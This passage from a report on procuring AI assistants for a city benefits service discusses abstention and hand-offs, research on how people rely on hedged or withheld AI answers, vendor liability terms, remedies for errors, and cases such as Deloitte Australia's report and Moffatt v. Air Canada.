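The contract should therefore state who staffs the hand-offs and how quickly they must respond. For the benefits assistant, a reasonable starting point might be the same day for questions about appeal deadlines and two working days for questions about eligibility. An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count as a response. If the city provides the staff, the vendor shouldn't lose money when responses are late. If the vendor provides the staff, the city needs the right to inspect the queue.

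The system should pass on the resident's own words, the facts already supplied, the reason for abstaining, the relevant documents and any deadline. It is less obvious whether the system should also pass on its best guess.

### How people respond when a system declines

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how seeing an AI's prediction affects people's judgment of cases the AI has deferred to them. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that an AI system had deferred because its model was uncertain. Depending on the image, participants were told only that the AI had deferred, only its prediction, both or neither. The researchers chose the images so that the predictions were right half the time.

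People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. But on images that the AI had misclassified, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% across the other conditions. This loss of 8.7 percentage points was larger than the 5.1-point gain from seeing correct predictions.

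Bondi and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. The results still give the city a reason to withhold the system's guess until the caseworker has reached a view.

Seeing a guess may also make staff less likely to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer questions, with or without the option to consult an AI. One of the studies had 310 participants and six questions. People with AI advice were less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

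The wording of an uncertain response can affect how much residents rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a first-person expression of uncertainty, participants agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Participants still accepted some wrong answers even with the first-person wording.

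*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening words. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for both "I'm fairly sure it's" and "I would answer it's", and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". These percentages appear to rest on only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little.

The gap between 4% and 68% matters when a model changes, because a new version could give the same number of wrong answers in more confident words, and far more residents would act on them. A summary on news.baeke.info (2026) of Microsoft's guidance warns that a replacement model can hedge more or less than the old one even if its error rate stays the same. The acceptance test should therefore compare the two versions' wording as well as their scores.

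Abstaining can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. One group had AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups got sound advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

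| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts, but the fall among non-experts wasn't statistically significant by itself. The comparison is also complicated because, where one condition gave no advice, the other recommended a different but equally good option. Some experts may have stopped listening because that advice was needless, so abstention may have helped partly by avoiding bad interruptions. A buyer can reasonably expect confident caseworkers to tolerate abstention, but should test it separately with residents.

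### What vendors promise and what buyers want

The large AI developers promise very little about accuracy in their standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement with *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, a template for buyers by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free | No guarantee that content will be accurate | Outputs must meet the buyer's written requirements, and the system must be fit for purpose |
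| Responsibility for checking | The customer, who must also warn users | The customer | The vendor must test for bias and other harm before use |
| General limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | No cap in the template |
| Cover for other people's claims | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, violations of other rights and breaches of law |

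OpenAI replaced its agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reports that the new version has the same 12-month cap. Extra terms can apply to particular products. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely primarily or solely on its output for decisions about a patient.

A cap of 12 months' fees can be small compared with the harm. If the city pays $80,000 a year for 100,000 questions and each wrong answer costs $120, the cap would cover about 667 errors. Vendor B would make that many in the first month. Some of the loss would fall on residents or count as indirect damage, which both companies' terms generally exclude. The city should therefore state in the contract that deductions for wrong answers reduce the price and don't count towards the cap.

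The vendor has a similar problem if it built the assistant on another company's model. If it pays the developer $10,000 a year, it may be able to recover no more than that from the developer, however much it owes the city. This is a fair reason for a small vendor to resist unlimited liability, but it doesn't justify refusing to control its own threshold and instructions.

The template by Lutz and colleagues makes the vendor liable even for losses caused by the "unpredictable behavior" of its algorithms. This could encourage the vendor to decline too often, as full liability did in the hospital example. The clause requiring outputs to meet the buyer's written requirements is more useful, but it protects abstention only if the buyer lists abstention among them.

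A middle course is to assign each risk to whoever controls it, as Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends. The vendor would pay for errors that followed an unapproved change, and the city for errors caused by its own outdated rules. terms.law's *AI Vendor Contracts* proposes a separate liability cap for made-up answers, set at three to five times the annual fees, and would require vendors to disclose known patterns of error. It says some vendors cover such claims only if the customer follows agreed safeguards, such as human review. A buyer should check that lowering the threshold wouldn't cancel that cover.

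OpenAI's agreement also lets a customer leave after an update that materially reduces the service's functionality. That probably doesn't protect abstention, because a model that abstains less answers more questions and so appears to do more. The customer has only five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, which is too little time for a proper test.

### Remedies that don't reward concealment

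A **service credit** reduces a later bill when the vendor misses a target. It is easy to administer, but a buyer that leaves may never benefit from it. **Correction at the vendor's cost** works well for a report the vendor can redo. For an assistant, it should also include finding and contacting the residents who got wrong answers, which requires a log. **Withheld payment** gives the buyer leverage before it pays. **Termination** prevents further errors but also disrupts the buyer's work, so the threat is less convincing for small failures.

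Each of these can give a vendor a reason to hide errors if its own reports determine the consequence, and termination gives the strongest reason. Suppose the vendor finds a fault that the city has a 20% chance of discovering, and discovery would end an $80,000 contract. Hiding the fault costs the vendor an expected $16,000, so reporting it makes financial sense only if the consequences of reporting cost less than that.

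Withholding a whole payment creates a similar problem when the vendor is close to the target, as do credits that start at a fixed cutoff. A vendor with an error rate of 6.1% and a cap of 6% has a strong reason to relabel a few wrong answers. A modest deduction for each error in the city's own random sample gives the vendor less to gain from not reporting errors, because staying silent doesn't change which cases the city draws.

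The contract can also set lower charges for faults the vendor reports itself. It can reserve termination for concealment, unapproved changes and repeated failure. A vendor may also have a reason to conceal errors if correcting them would require tracing thousands of residents at great expense, so the parties could agree to share that cost when the vendor reports a fault promptly.

### Who bore the loss: Deloitte and Air Canada

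In 2025 Deloitte Australia produced a report costing about A$440,000 for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers. An academic, Christopher Rudge, found that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

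Deloitte lost part of its fee and had to correct the work, but the department had already published the errors. Paying in instalments gave the parties an obvious amount to refund, but the refund depended on an outsider noticing the errors. The drafting process should have left a visible gap wherever it failed to find a source. The department could have tested for this simply by looking up every reference before accepting the report.

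In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company that deployed the system bore the loss. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, although the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

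The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but the link didn't excuse the wrong answer. If the chatbot had offered only the link, or passed the question to staff, Moffatt would have had no false promise to rely on. The tribunal didn't decide whether a software supplier should reimburse the airline, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. A business that wants reimbursement from its supplier needs a contract term providing for it, though for a loss this small the legal work would cost more than the claim.

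### What certification and insurance add

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a review of a vendor's safeguards with technical testing. It covers areas such as security, privacy and reliability, including whether an agent makes up answers. This can save a buyer much of the work of checking a vendor's general practices.

A certificate can't establish how well the benefits assistant abstains, because that depends on the city's rules and settings. The city should ask which version the testers examined, how many unanswerable questions they used, whether "I don't know" counted as a success and whether they measured over-abstention. It should still run its own test.

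Insurance can provide money that a small vendor doesn't have. Lutz and colleagues' template requires cyber-liability cover of at least $5 million per occurrence and $10 million a year. But cyber policies mainly cover events such as data breaches, so the buyer should check that the policy also covers losses from a wrong answer.

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy needs a suitable measure of performance, because an improvement could count as a failure under a policy triggered by lower accuracy. In the earlier example, the stricter setting lowers Vendor B's accuracy from 64% to 57% of all questions but also reduces its wrong answers from 80 to 28.

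### Buyers who must accept standard terms

A small charity or town can rarely rewrite a large developer's contract, but it may have more success with the local company that configures the product. That company can promise to give notice, keep old instructions and rerun a test, even though it can't control when the model is retired.

The buyer can also choose a named model version that is well short of its retirement date. Anthropic lists the earliest date it may retire each active model, which is 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Microsoft's service, customers can choose whether a standard deployment upgrades when a new default version appears, upgrades only when its current version is retired, or never upgrades and eventually stops working.

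Simple rules outside the model can protect the most important abstentions. A form can require a savings figure before a question reaches the model, and a filter can send every question about appeal deadlines to staff. Neither rule depends on the developer's terms or how the model behaves. They won't catch every unanswerable question, so the buyer should also keep the assistant's scope narrow and display a staffed phone number.

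A test of 50 answerable questions and an unanswerable version of each would take a small team a few hours to grade. The team can run it monthly and before switching models, although it will reliably detect only large changes. The team should keep the questions and results outside the developer's platform. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it had to move their tests elsewhere.

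The buyer can also limit how much it would lose by leaving. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due when the contract ends, unless the customer terminates for cause. A small buyer should therefore avoid a large commitment until the assistant has been through at least one model change, even if it gives up a discount.
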